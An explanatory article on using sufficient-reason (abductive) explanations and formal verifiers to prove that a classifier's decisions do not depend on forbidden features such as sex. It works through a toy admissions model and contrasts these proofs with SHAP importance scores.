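# Can sufficient-reason explanations prove that a model ignores forbidden features?

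## What it means for a model to ignore a feature

A classifier is a function that assigns a class to every possible input, such as "approve" or "refuse" to a loan application. Developers usually train classifiers on past cases, and a trained classifier may rely on any pattern that helped predict the outcome, including patterns its developers would reject if they knew about them. For some features, the people responsible for the decisions must be able to show that the feature plays no part. Since 2018, researchers in formal methods have studied explanations called sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of an input's feature values that guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. Because this guarantee is logical, a sufficient reason seems a natural way to certify that a classifier ignores a feature, but whether it can do so depends first on what "ignores" means.

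Lending has the most explicit legal rule. In the United States, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B, bars creditors from considering a prohibited basis, such as sex, in any system of evaluating creditworthiness. The rule has exceptions, so lawyers have to settle which features are forbidden before anyone can try to prove that a model ignores them. For example, a statistically sound scoring system may use age if it does not count against elderly applicants. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, an amendment in effect since July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking criterion could count as discrimination because of its results. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*,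 reported that two organizations challenged the amendments in court in October. While the amendment stands, compliance with the federal credit rule depends largely on whether the lender used the characteristic itself or a proxy chosen on purpose.

Medicine has a similar problem, though no statute forbids the feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) gives the example of a model that may be using a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. Such a watermark can indicate which machine or ward an image came from, and therefore something about how ill the patients there tend to be. A hospital that relies on the model would want to know that the watermark does not drive the diagnosis, including for images it has not yet taken.

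### A classifier small enough to write out

The sections that follow return repeatedly to a toy classifier for college admission, which Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use to illustrate their theory. It has four features, each true or false: good grades (G), entrance exam passed (E), male (M) and rich hometown (R). An input is one complete setting of the four, and the decision is the class that the classifier returns for that input. The rule is:

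admit if (G and E) or (G and M) or (G and R)

The decision is not allowed to depend on M and R, the forbidden features, which the fairness literature usually calls "protected". G and E are permitted. Each of the four features is true or false, so there are 16 possible inputs. The table lists the decision for each input and includes Darwiche and Hirth's names for five of the inputs.

| Permitted features | not M, not R | not M, R | M, not R | M, R |
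|---|---|---|---|---|
| not G, not E | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| not G, E | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| G, not E | deny (Nancy) | admit (Heather) | admit (Scott) | admit (Bob) |
| G, E | admit | admit (Lisa) | admit | admit |

Each row contains inputs with the same permitted features, so moving along a row changes only the forbidden features. In three of the rows, the outcome stays the same throughout. In the row for applicants with good grades who failed the exam (the third row), the outcome depends entirely on sex and hometown.

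### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest useful claim concerns a single decision. Write κ for the classifier, v for the input in question, and x_P = v_P to mean that inputs x and v agree on every permitted feature. The decision on v does not depend on the forbidden features when

for all x: if x_P = v_P, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The condition is that the decision stays the same whatever values the forbidden features take, as long as the permitted features are unchanged. In the table, an input meets this condition exactly when every entry in its row is the same. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased when the condition fails. Lisa's admission is unbiased, since any applicant with good grades who passed the exam gets in.

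Bob's admission is biased, but an auditor who changes one forbidden feature at a time would miss it. Bob is still admitted if only his sex changes, because his hometown is rich, or if only his hometown changes, because he is male. The decision changes only when both features do, which gives him the same features as Nancy. The definition therefore has to cover every combination of forbidden features. With two true-or-false features, the full check takes four runs of the classifier. A watermark that covers a few hundred pixels has far too many combinations to test this way.

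A stronger claim is that none of the decisions examined is biased. An audit of past cases can establish this by applying the same condition to each input in a finite collection, but the result covers nothing outside that collection. Suppose a college's applicants so far had all either passed the exam or had poor grades. Every decision on record would be unbiased, but the next applicant could be Nancy, whose decision is biased. Random test cases can also miss biased decisions. Four of the 16 inputs have biased decisions, yet an auditor who draws ten at random (with replacement) and checks each one fully still misses all four with probability 0.75^10, or about 6 percent. With forty true-or-false features, there are about a trillion inputs, and only a handful may have biased decisions, in which case ten random draws would almost certainly miss them.

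The strongest claim covers every decision the classifier could ever make:

for all v and all x: if x_P = v_P, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A model has whole-model independence if any two inputs that agree on the permitted features receive the same decision. Every row of the table would then have to be uniform, and the third row is not. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) defines a property close to this one, "fairness through unawareness", which means that the prediction process does not explicitly use protected attributes. The two properties can differ because a formula may mention a feature without depending on it. The rule "(G and M) or (G and not M)" contains M twice but always gives the same answer as G alone. Whole-model independence depends only on which decision each input receives, however the rule is written. A developer can guarantee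 it by deleting the forbidden features from the input, which a later section discusses. Gajane and Pechenizkiy also warn that unawareness is not enough to prevent discrimination, since permitted features may reveal the forbidden ones.

The claim someone needs depends on their position. A rejected applicant who contests the outcome is asking about one decision, while a lender whose duty extends to "any system" of evaluation has to defend something close to the strongest claim.

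### Proving a claim about all inputs

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in some region, or else to find a counterexample. For whole-model independence, it looks for two inputs with the same permitted features and different decisions. In the running example this means two copies of the classifier that share G and E but have separate forbidden features, M and R in the first copy and M′ and R′ in the second. The verifier then asks whether the first copy can admit while the second denies:

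G and (E or M or R) is true, and G and (E or M′ or R′) is false.

The first half forces G to be true. The second half then forces E, M′ and R′ to be false, so M or R must be true for the first half to hold. Three solutions remain, pairing Nancy with Scott, Heather or Bob. Any one of them refutes the claim. If the college changed its rule to "G and E", a solution would have to make "G and E" both true and false. No solution could exist, which would prove the claim.

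How far anyone can rely on a verifier depends on whether it is sound, meaning it never certifies anything false, and complete, meaning it always reaches an answer. Either property is easy to get without the other. For example, a program that returns "unknown" for every question is sound, and one that returns "proved" for every question is complete. A verifier that issues certificates must be sound, but it can be incomplete, because it will then sometimes give no result but still never certify anything false.

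The search above is an instance of the satisfiability problem (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some input makes a Boolean circuit output 1 (Darwiche, 2020, *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*). A SAT solver sets variables one by one, works out what each choice forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating it. They can often solve very large formulas, although the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of variables.

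SAT is the standard example of a problem in NP, which is roughly the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For SAT, the evidence is the satisfying input. Checking it takes one run through the circuit, though finding it may take a long time.

In the class coNP, the "no" answers are the ones with short evidence. The question "Is this classifier independent of its forbidden features?" is in coNP, assuming that the classifier runs quickly. A pair like Scott and Nancy is enough to prove a "no", but a "yes" means that no such pair exists, and nobody knows a general way to give short evidence for that. The same holds for the claim about one decision. Much of the difficulty in what follows arises because a person who wants a certificate is trying to prove the "yes", which is harder to document.

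Questions that combine "some" and "all" can belong to harder classes. The answer to "Are there ten features whose values alone fix this decision?" is yes if there is some set of ten features for which the decision holds under all settings of the remaining features. This question is one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy, and each further switch between "some" and "all" can add another level. Counting can also lead to harder classes. Darwiche describes the class PP, which contains NP, through the question of whether most inputs make a circuit output 1. For the admission rule the answer is no, since it admits seven of 16 inputs. Darwiche also describes classes that combine counting with search.

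### Why an importance score is not a proof

Many practitioners would approach the question without a verifier. They would compute an importance score for each feature and check that the forbidden ones score near zero. Two popular tools for this are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior near one input, so its scores describe an approximation that need not hold further away. SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a set S of features, let a(S) be the classifier's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest vary. With n features in all, the score of feature i is

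the sum, over all sets S without i, of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [a(S with i) − a(S)].

In practice SHAP estimates these averages from samples. But even the exact score is an average of averages, while each of the three claims above is a "for all" statement. A single exception refutes such a statement, but it may barely change an average, or another exception may cancel it out.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with exact scores, so there is no sampling error. Their classifier is a decision tree over four features, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 on only three of its 16 inputs, those where feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0 and stays 0 if feature 1 changes, so this decision does not depend on feature 1. Changing only one of the other three features flips the output.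 Yet for this input, feature 1 gets the largest score in absolute value, 0.1719, against 0.1198 for each of the others.

The formula adds feature 1 to each of eight sets of other fixed features. In seven of them, at least one other feature is still free to vary, and fixing feature 1 at 0 raises the average output. The eighth set fixes features 2, 3 and 4, so it is the only one that concerns the actual decision, and there feature 1 contributes zero. A defender of Shapley values could correctly say that the score reflects feature 1's effect on other inputs. But because the score mixes the classifier's behavior at this input with its behavior elsewhere, it cannot show whether feature 1 matters to this single decision.

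Such cases are not rare among small functions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that they exist, and Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. They call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it appears in none of the decision's sufficient reasons. In 61.72 percent of the functions, at least one input had an irrelevant feature that scored higher than a relevant one. In 1.90 percent, an irrelevant feature had the highest score, as in the decision tree. The count does not measure how often this happens in trained models with many features.

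For certification, the more dangerous error is a score of zero on a feature that matters. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. The model outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it outputs −0.5 or 1.5, depending on feature 2. At the input where both features are 1, changing feature 1 alone changes the output, but changing feature 2 alone does not. Yet feature 1 scores exactly 0, because its two contributions, +1/8 and −1/8, cancel, while feature 2 scores 0.25. If feature 1 were the applicant's sex, an auditor who looked for a zero score would clear the model at an input where sex alone decides the result.

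Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result for SHAP and related methods. For model classes about as rich as ordinary neural networks, no rule for interpreting the scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing on whether the output is sensitive to a feature near a given input. This is a worst-case theorem, so the scores may still be informative about many particular models, but a score of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature. They found that querying the model many times around the input works better, though this also tests only a sample of inputs.

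Sampling adds errors of its own. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) reports a test on a small network trained on handwritten digits. Some pixels had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they could not affect any output. On average, 47 percent of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant were of this kind. The share fell from about 57 percent with 10,000 samples to 37 percent with a million, while the computing time rose from 4.7 to 173.6 seconds. These false alarms would waste an auditor's time but would not lead to a false certification.

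To repair this, Létoffé and colleagues replace the average output with a value that is 1 if fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction for all inputs, and 0 otherwise. A feature's exact score is then zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant to the decision. But computing that score requires answering the verifier's question for one set of features after another. For complex models, where this is too slow, their tool checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, which can miss a dependence. In the admission example, if the sample leaves out Nancy, every admission in the third row looks independent of sex and hometown.

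## What a sufficient reason proves about one decision

Importance scores rely on averages, whereas a sufficient reason provides a guarantee. If a sufficient reason contains no forbidden feature, no change to the forbidden features can alter the decision. A forbidden feature in one sufficient reason does not prove that the decision is biased, because the same decision may have another sufficient reason without that feature.

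### From prime implicants to sufficient reasons

The concept comes from Boolean logic. An implicant of a formula is a combination of feature values that is enough to make the formula true. It is prime if removing any of its values makes it insufficient. The college's admission rule has three prime implicants: "G and E", "G and M" and "G and R". "G and E and M" also guarantees admission, but it is not prime, because "G and E" is enough without M. The formula for denial is the negation of this rule, and its prime implicants are "not G" and "not E and not M and not R".

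AI researchers had earlier used prime implicants to diagnose faulty devices. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used them to explain individual decisions. Their classifiers compute the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold. They converted each classifier into a decision diagram that gives the same answer on every input. They then defined a "PI-explanation" of a decision as a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision and has no smaller subset that also guarantees it. Darwiche and Hirth later renamed it a "sufficient reason".

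To state this exactly, let S be a set of features and write x_S = v_S when the inputs x and v agree on all of them. S is a sufficient set for the decision on v when

for all x: if x_S = v_S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. The set of all features is always sufficient, because only v agrees with v on every feature. Every decision therefore has at least one sufficient reason, which can be the empty set when the classifier gives every input the same answer. The formula is the same as the condition for an unbiased decision, with S in place of the permitted features P.

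Some authors use the term more loosely. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls any sufficient set a "local sufficient reason", even if it contains features that contribute nothing. An auditor can use either definition to clear a decision, since any sufficient set without forbidden features will do. But the set of all four features is sufficient for every college applicant, so finding M and R in a set that is not minimal is no evidence that the decision depends on them.

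Features can also have more than two values. In an example from *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026), a decision tree uses a person's age, blood type and weight. The positive decision on Susan has two sufficient reasons. One is that she is at least 55 and has blood type A, and the other is that she is at least 55 and overweight.

Shih and colleagues distinguish their explanations from "anchors", which are sets of feature values that make the same decision highly likely under some distribution of inputs. Some inputs that match an anchor can still get a different decision, and a forbidden feature could be the cause. An anchor without forbidden features therefore does not prove that the decision is independent of them.

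Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same concept from abduction, reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. Much of the literature therefore calls sufficient reasons "abductive explanations". Their method requires only that a solver can represent the model as constraints and check whether given feature values force the prediction. It does not convert the classifier into a diagram, and it can be applied to neural networks.

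Both groups tested their methods on classifiers that predict the party of a US House member from the member's record on 16 votes. For one Republican, Shih and colleagues found 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest with nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and found reasons of three to five votes for the same record. A sufficient reason is a fact about a particular classifier, so if a lender retrains its model, even on the same data, earlier certificates no longer apply.

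### Finding a reason by deletion

Ignatiev and colleagues compute a sufficient reason by deletion, an approach that Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, trace to a 1991 paper by Chinneck and Dravnieks on contradictory constraints in linear programs. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and then takes the features one at a time:

1. Free the next feature, so that it can take any value. Features freed earlier stay free.
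2. Ask the verifier whether any input with the remaining fixed values gets a different decision.
3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. If the verifier finds one, restore the feature's original value.

The features that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason. Lisa is not male (M), comes from a rich hometown (R), passed the exam (E) and has good grades (G). The table shows the algorithm applied to her admission, with the features in that order.

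| Feature to free | Values still fixed | Input with a different decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (not male) | G, E, R | none | M stays free |
| R (rich hometown) | G, E | none | R stays free |
| E (exam passed) | G | Nancy, with good grades and none of the other three | restore E |
| G (good grades) | E | any applicant with poor grades who passed the exam | restore G |

The result is {G, E}. If the algorithm starts with E instead, it can free the exam result, because good grades and a rich hometown are enough for admission. It can then free M, but not R, because good grades alone do not guarantee a place. The order E, M, R, G therefore gives {G, R}. Both answers are correct, but only {G, R} contains a forbidden feature.

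A single pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never breaks its guarantee. If the algorithm has to restore a feature, freeing that feature later would also fail, since fewer values would be fixed by then. With n features, the algorithm makes n calls to the verifier. Each call may be slow, and if one times out, the algorithm can restore the feature. The final set is still sufficient, so if it contains no forbidden features, it still proves that changing them can't change the decision. But a forbidden feature may be in the set only because the verifier timed out.

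The order in which features are freed matters even more for images. Ignatiev and colleagues explained how a small network tells a handwritten 1 from a 3, freeing pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. The algorithm freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. They call this result "perfectly correct from the logical perspective", although it gives people little idea of why the image looks like a 1. Other orders, such as starting with the pixels farthest from the center, gave different reasons for the same decision. If a medical image had a watermark in the bottom right corner, the original order could easily keep watermark pixels in the reason even if the diagnosis does not depend on them.

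Deletion also does not guarantee the shortest reason, as *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) notes about its own version of the algorithm. It finds a set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, but a different set may be smaller. Finding the smallest set is harder because it means checking whether some smaller set guarantees the decision for all values of the remaining features. In the voting data, Ignatiev and colleagues found that reasons from deletion contained 4.56 votes on average, while the smallest possible reasons contained 3.46. For three of their 12 datasets, the search for the smallest reasons did not finish within half an hour.

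### When a reason clears the decision

Darwiche and Hirth's Theorem 4 connects sufficient reasons to bias:

A decision is biased if and only if each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one forbidden feature.

Equivalently, a decision is unbiased if and only if at least one of its sufficient reasons contains only permitted features. This form is easier to prove.

Suppose first that S is a sufficient reason for the decision on v and contains only permitted features. Any input x that differs from v only in forbidden features then agrees with v on every feature in S. Because S is sufficient, x gets the same decision as v. The decision on v is therefore unbiased.

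Now suppose that the decision on v is unbiased. By definition, every input that agrees with v on the permitted features gets the same decision as v, so the set P of permitted features is a sufficient set. If we start the deletion algorithm with only P fixed, it ends with a sufficient reason inside P, because it never adds features. This sufficient reason contains no forbidden feature, which completes the proof.

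For Lisa, {G, E} is enough to show that the decision was unbiased. An auditor who computed only {G, R} would see Lisa's hometown in the explanation and might report bias, even though the college would have admitted her from any hometown. To establish bias from reasons alone, the auditor would have to show that every sufficient reason for the decision contains a forbidden feature. The Republican's record had 30 reasons, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

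The algorithm can avoid this problem by trying to free the forbidden features first, while all the permitted features are still fixed. If the decision is unbiased, the permitted features are sufficient by themselves, so the algorithm frees every forbidden feature and the final reason contains none. If the verifier finds a counterexample during this phase, that input differs from v only in forbidden features, which proves that the decision is biased. One run is therefore enough to determine whether the decision is biased, provided that the verifier resolves every query.

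Someone could still object that hometown counted in Lisa's favor, since it would have secured her place if she had failed the exam. This is a good objection to the college's rule, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that if any reason contains a forbidden feature, the classifier makes a biased decision on some input. But the objection does not show that Lisa's own admission depended on her hometown. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, have terms for both views. They call a decision "existentially fair" if at least one of its reasons is free of forbidden features, and "universally fair" if all of them are. Lisa's admission is existentially fair but not universally fair.

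### Why forbidden features have to vary together

Bob would still be admitted if either his sex or his hometown changed, but not if both did. His admission has two sufficient reasons, {G, M} and {G, R}. Each contains a forbidden feature, though not the same one, so by Theorem 4 the decision is biased.

Suppose the college hires one auditor to check for dependence on sex and another to check for dependence on hometown. The first finds {G, R}, which doesn't contain M, and correctly certifies that changing Bob's sex alone would make no difference. The second finds {G, M} and correctly certifies the same for his hometown. Yet Bob's admission did depend on sex and hometown taken together. Separate certificates for each forbidden feature therefore don't prove that a decision ignores all of them, so an auditor has to treat the forbidden features as one group.

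An algorithm can make the same mistake if, to save time, it tests each feature separately, with all the others fixed, and then frees every feature that passed. For Bob, both M and R would pass. But if both are freed, only his good grades and failed exam stay fixed, and those don't guarantee admission. Boumazouza and colleagues warn in their Proposition 4.1 that "two features may be individually irrelevant yet jointly critical". Their method frees features in batches to handle larger neural networks, and any method that does this needs a check that covers the whole batch.

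The deletion algorithm avoids the mistake because it keeps freed features free. After it frees M, it tests R with M still free, finds Nancy and restores R. Separate tests are safe for adding features, however. If freeing one feature changes the decision with all the others fixed, that feature belongs to every sufficient reason. If the feature is forbidden, one such test is enough to show bias.

Bob's case also shows that a bias check can miss a feature's effect if it changes only that feature. *ReasonX* (2026) treats it as initial evidence of discrimination, calling for further investigation, if a prediction changes when one or more sensitive features change and nothing else does. In one of its experiments, sex had the largest impact, followed by age, and changing race alone never altered a prediction. That result rules out an effect of race by itself, but predictions could still depend on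 race together with sex or age, as Bob's admission depends on his hometown together with his sex.

### A direct test

The proof of Theorem 4 also shows that an auditor can find out whether a decision is biased without computing a reason. The decision is unbiased exactly when the permitted features form a sufficient set, an equivalence that Cooper and Bousdira also use in their proofs. So the auditor can fix all the permitted features, let all the forbidden ones vary together, and use the verifier to check whether the decision can change. This takes one query, while the deletion algorithm takes one per feature.

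If the forbidden features have only a few possible values, the auditor does not need a verifier. Suppose a lender's model receives the applicant's gender, with two possible values, and ethnic group, with five. The auditor runs the model on all ten combinations, leaving the rest of the application unchanged. The original decision is unbiased if all ten decisions agree and biased otherwise. This is a complete proof because no other combinations exist. It also works for a model whose internals are secret, as long as the model always returns the same output for the same input.

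The number of runs is the product of the number of values each forbidden feature can take. Adding age in whole years, with 60 possible values, would bring the total to 600, which is still easy for most models. Thirty forbidden features with two values each would require more than a billion runs, and a continuous feature has infinitely many possible values. In those cases, the auditor needs a verifier that can analyze all the combinations at once.

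For some logical formulas, the same test can be done by hand. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, consider rules written as a list of conditions that must all hold, where each condition is a series of alternatives joined by "or". The admission rule can take this form:

G and (E or M or R).

To find the applicants whom the college admits regardless of M and R, delete M and R from every condition. This leaves "G and E". The deletion is valid because each condition has to hold for all values of the forbidden features, including the values that make M and R useless as alternatives. The applicants who satisfy the original rule but not "G and E" are Heather, Scott and Bob, so theirs are the biased admissions. The rule for denial is

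(not G or not E) and (not G or not M) and (not G or not R).

Deleting the forbidden features leaves "not G", because "not G" implies the first condition. Every denial for poor grades is therefore unbiased, and the only biased denial is Nancy's. The calculation takes time proportional to the length of the formula, but trained models rarely come in this form.

### What the reason adds

One query can settle whether a decision is biased, so a sufficient reason is worth computing mainly for what it proves about other inputs. Darwiche and Hirth show that any two decisions that share a sufficient reason must be the same. If the shared reason contains no forbidden feature, both decisions are also unbiased by Theorem 4. Cooper and Bousdira call the set of inputs that match a reason its "coverage". Darwiche and Marquis describe the same set as a population. They show that the classifier makes the same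 decision for every input in it, and that dropping any feature from the reason would add inputs with a different decision.

For an applicant with poor grades who passed the exam, the direct test varies sex and hometown and shows that the model returns a denial for all four resulting inputs. The sufficient reason for the denial, {not G}, shows that the model returns a denial for all eight inputs with poor grades, whether or not the applicant passed the exam. Lisa's sufficient reason, {G, E}, adds nothing to the direct test because it contains every permitted feature and so covers the same four inputs.

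With n true-or-false features, a reason that contains k of them covers 2^(n − k) inputs, so each feature the algorithm frees doubles the coverage. In one of Ignatiev and colleagues' datasets, which has 14 features, the reasons ranged from one feature to all 14. If a reason contains all 14, it covers only the input itself, and changing any one feature could flip the decision. The decision would therefore be biased if any of the features were forbidden.

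But coverage counts possible inputs, many of which may never occur, so a reason that covers thousands of inputs may match only one real applicant. A reason is still useful because it applies to any future applicant who matches it, without running the verifier again. It is also easy to challenge, because a single input with the listed values and a different decision refutes it.

### An audit of 1,257 predictions

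*Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity* (Sonna, Momo and Grastien, 2026) applies this approach to a trained single-layer neural network that predicts whether a person seeks mental health treatment. The network uses 19 yes-or-no features derived from the Mental Health in Tech Survey, which contains answers from 1,257 people in the technology industry. These features include whether the person is older than 31, has a family history of mental health problems and feels able to discuss mental health with coworkers. The network's predictions were right for 74 percent of the people. The only forbidden feature was gender, coded as male or not male.

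The researchers translated the network into a formula for an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false logic. They then ran the deletion algorithm for each person, requiring the explanation to exclude gender. They found such an explanation for 864 predictions, or 68.73 percent. No such explanation exists for the other 393, of which 290 were predictions that the person would not seek treatment and 103 that the person would.

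The worked example is a man who the network predicts will seek treatment. The algorithm frees his gender in the second of its 19 steps and keeps eight features, including his family history and his ability to talk to a supervisor about mental health. Since gender is not one of the eight, the prediction is unbiased. The other 11 features are free, so the same reason proves the prediction unbiased for 2^11, or 2,048, possible inputs. Flipping his gender and running the network again would have proved this for only two.

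Theorem 4 fully supports the division into 864 unbiased and 393 biased predictions. Because gender is a single yes-or-no feature, each of the 393 predictions would change if only the person's recorded gender changed. The researchers could have obtained these totals without a solver by running the network once more for each person with gender flipped, but they needed the solver for the explanations. The theorem does not give the number of people for whom gender appears in at least one sufficient reason. That number may be higher than 393, since some of the 864 may be in Lisa's position.

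Sonna and colleagues also conclude that the model is biased, which follows because one biased decision makes a model biased by definition. They add that gender leads to more biased decisions among negative predictions than among positive ones. This is true of the counts, and the paper's percentages imply that it is also true of the rates, at about 47 percent of negative predictions and 16 percent of positive ones. But it does not show which gender the network's dependence affects more. If being recorded as male always pushed the network toward predicting no treatment, all 290 people with biased negative predictions would be men, and none of the 103 with biased positive predictions would be. About 79 percent of the respondents are men, so the biased decisions would affect 29 percent of the men and 39 percent of everyone else, even though more men would be affected in total.

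The authors also say that some of the bias may reflect real differences, such as postpartum depression, and that people need to separate useful personalization from harmful discrimination. Theorem 4 cannot make that distinction, because "biased" here means only that the prediction depends on gender.

They repeated the test for each of the other features. Only family history, at 627 predictions, was indispensable more often than gender. Age was indispensable in 230 predictions, so changing age alone would not change the other 1,027. These separate results would not be enough for an employer that had to exclude both age and gender. At most 864 predictions can be independent of both features, but the true number may be lower because some people may be in Bob's position. Running the network on all four combinations of age group and gender for each person would give the exact number.

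## From single decisions to the whole model

An auditor who has cleared many decisions one by one will be tempted to conclude that the model behind them ignores the forbidden features. Step by step, the argument is:

1. For every decision examined, the auditor has found a sufficient reason without forbidden features.
2. By Theorem 4, a decision with such a reason does not depend on the forbidden features.
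3. Therefore, none of the examined decisions depends on them.
4. Therefore, the model ignores them.

The first three steps hold if the verifier is sound. The fourth does not follow, because the model may treat an unexamined input differently.

In the admission example, {not G} shows that the decisions for all eight inputs with poor grades are unbiased, and {G, E} shows the same for the four inputs with good grades and a passed exam. An auditor could examine these 12 inputs, find a reason without forbidden features every time, and wrongly conclude that the model ignores those features, since the other four decisions (Nancy's, Heather's, Scott's and Bob's) are all biased. Examining the 12 unbiased decisions more closely may not reveal the problem either, because {not G} is the only sufficient reason for seven of the eight inputs with poor grades, so no explanation of those denials would include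 sex or hometown.

### What a random sample supports

If the auditor chose the decisions at random, they can draw a weaker conclusion. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 applications and clears every one. If a share p of all decisions in the population is biased, the probability of drawing none of them is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.1 percent of the decisions are biased. For n clean draws, the bound is roughly 3/n.

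This may be enough for some purposes, but a lender that decides a million applications a year could stay within the bound and still make 1,000 biased decisions. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million draws.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled from. If the college began recruiting at schools where many applicants have good grades but fail the exam, the share of biased decisions would rise sharply, even though the model had not changed. Sampling uniformly from all possible inputs does not solve this problem, because real applicants may be concentrated in the small part of the input space where the model is biased.

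### How an unbiased decision can expose a biased model

The sampling argument uses only one fact about each decision, which is whether it is biased. The sufficient reasons contain more information than that. Darwiche and Hirth call a classifier biased if at least one of its decisions is biased, which is the same as failing whole-model independence. Their Theorem 5 is:

A classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a forbidden feature.

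One direction follows from Theorem 4. A biased classifier makes a biased decision, and every sufficient reason for that decision contains a forbidden feature.

For the other direction, Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning*, construct two inputs that prove the bias. Suppose S is a sufficient reason for the decision on v and contains some forbidden features. Because S is minimal, its other features are not sufficient on their own, so some input z agrees with v on all of them but gets a different decision. Let y be z with the forbidden features in S changed to their values in v. Then y agrees with v on all of S, so it gets the same decision as v. Therefore y and z get different decisions, although they differ only in forbidden features.

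Lisa's admission is unbiased, but {G, R} is one of its sufficient reasons. Without R, the remaining {G} is not sufficient, because Nancy has good grades but does not get in. Heather differs from Nancy only in having a rich hometown, and she does get in. The explanation of Lisa's admission has therefore led to proof that the model is biased.

An auditor who uses the deletion algorithm can get this pair with little extra work. The algorithm keeps R in Lisa's reason because the verifier returned Nancy as a counterexample, so the auditor only has to change Nancy's hometown. If R is in the set because the verifier timed out, the auditor has no counterexample, and the set proves nothing about bias.

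In the admission example, eight of the 16 inputs have at least one reason with a forbidden feature. Four of these are the inputs with biased decisions. Three more are applicants who have good grades, passed the exam, and are male, from a rich hometown, or both. The last is the applicant with none of the four features, whose denial has {not E, not M, not R} as a second reason. An auditor who lists every reason for ten randomly drawn inputs would miss the model's bias with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. An auditor who checks only whether each of the ten decisions is biased would miss it about 6 percent of the time.

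Darwiche and Hirth also give a version of this test that does not check the reasons one by one. They join all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or" and call the result the complete reason. Lisa's is "(G and E) or (G and R)". By their Theorem 7, a classifier is biased if setting a forbidden feature to true in some decision's complete reason gives a different condition from setting it to false. Lisa's complete reason reduces to "G" with R true and to "G and E" with R false, so the model is biased. M does not appear in her complete reason, so her case provides no evidence about whether the model is biased by sex.

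A model can be biased even if the reasons for one of its decisions include no forbidden feature. Darwiche and Hirth describe a second admissions classifier, in which hometown is the only forbidden feature. Two applicants, Robin and April, passed the exam, are applying for the first time, and have good grades and work experience, but only Robin comes from a rich hometown. The classifier admits both, and neither decision is biased. Three of Robin's five sufficient reasons include the rich hometown, which proves that the classifier is biased. April's two sufficient reasons contain only permitted features, so an auditor who checked only her decision would not detect the bias.

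Theorem 5 also implies that a model is independent of its forbidden features exactly when no sufficient reason for any decision contains one. For a whole model, it therefore doesn't matter whether one reason without forbidden features is enough for each decision, as in Lisa's case, or whether all the reasons must be free of them. If every possible decision has at least one reason without forbidden features, every decision is unbiased, so the model is unbiased and no reason for any decision can contain a forbidden feature. Cooper and Bousdira prove that the two standards are equivalent for whole models as long as no constraint links forbidden features to permitted ones.

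Ignatiev and colleagues point out that, counterintuitively, it may be computationally easier to test whether all reasons for all decisions are free of forbidden features than to test this for a single decision. For the whole model, the question is in coNP, because a pair like Nancy and Heather is enough to prove a "no". For a single decision, a "no" means that some minimal sufficient set of Lisa's feature values contains a forbidden one. To confirm that a set is sufficient, a verifier has to consider all inputs that match it, so the question is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

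### Covering every input with reasons

The fourth step of the auditor's argument becomes valid if the reasons together cover every possible input. An auditor can try to build such a collection as follows:

1. Ask a solver for an input that matches none of the reasons found so far.
2. Compute a sufficient reason for the decision on that input, freeing the forbidden features first.
3. If the reason contains no forbidden feature, add it to the collection and return to step 1. If it contains one, stop, because the decision is biased and so is the model.

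When the solver proves that the collected reasons cover every input, those reasons together prove that the whole model ignores the forbidden features. For the college's original rule, the procedure finds {G, E} and {not G}, then stops at one of the four biased inputs. If the college changed its rule to "G and E", the reasons {G, E}, {not G} and {not E} would cover all 16 inputs.

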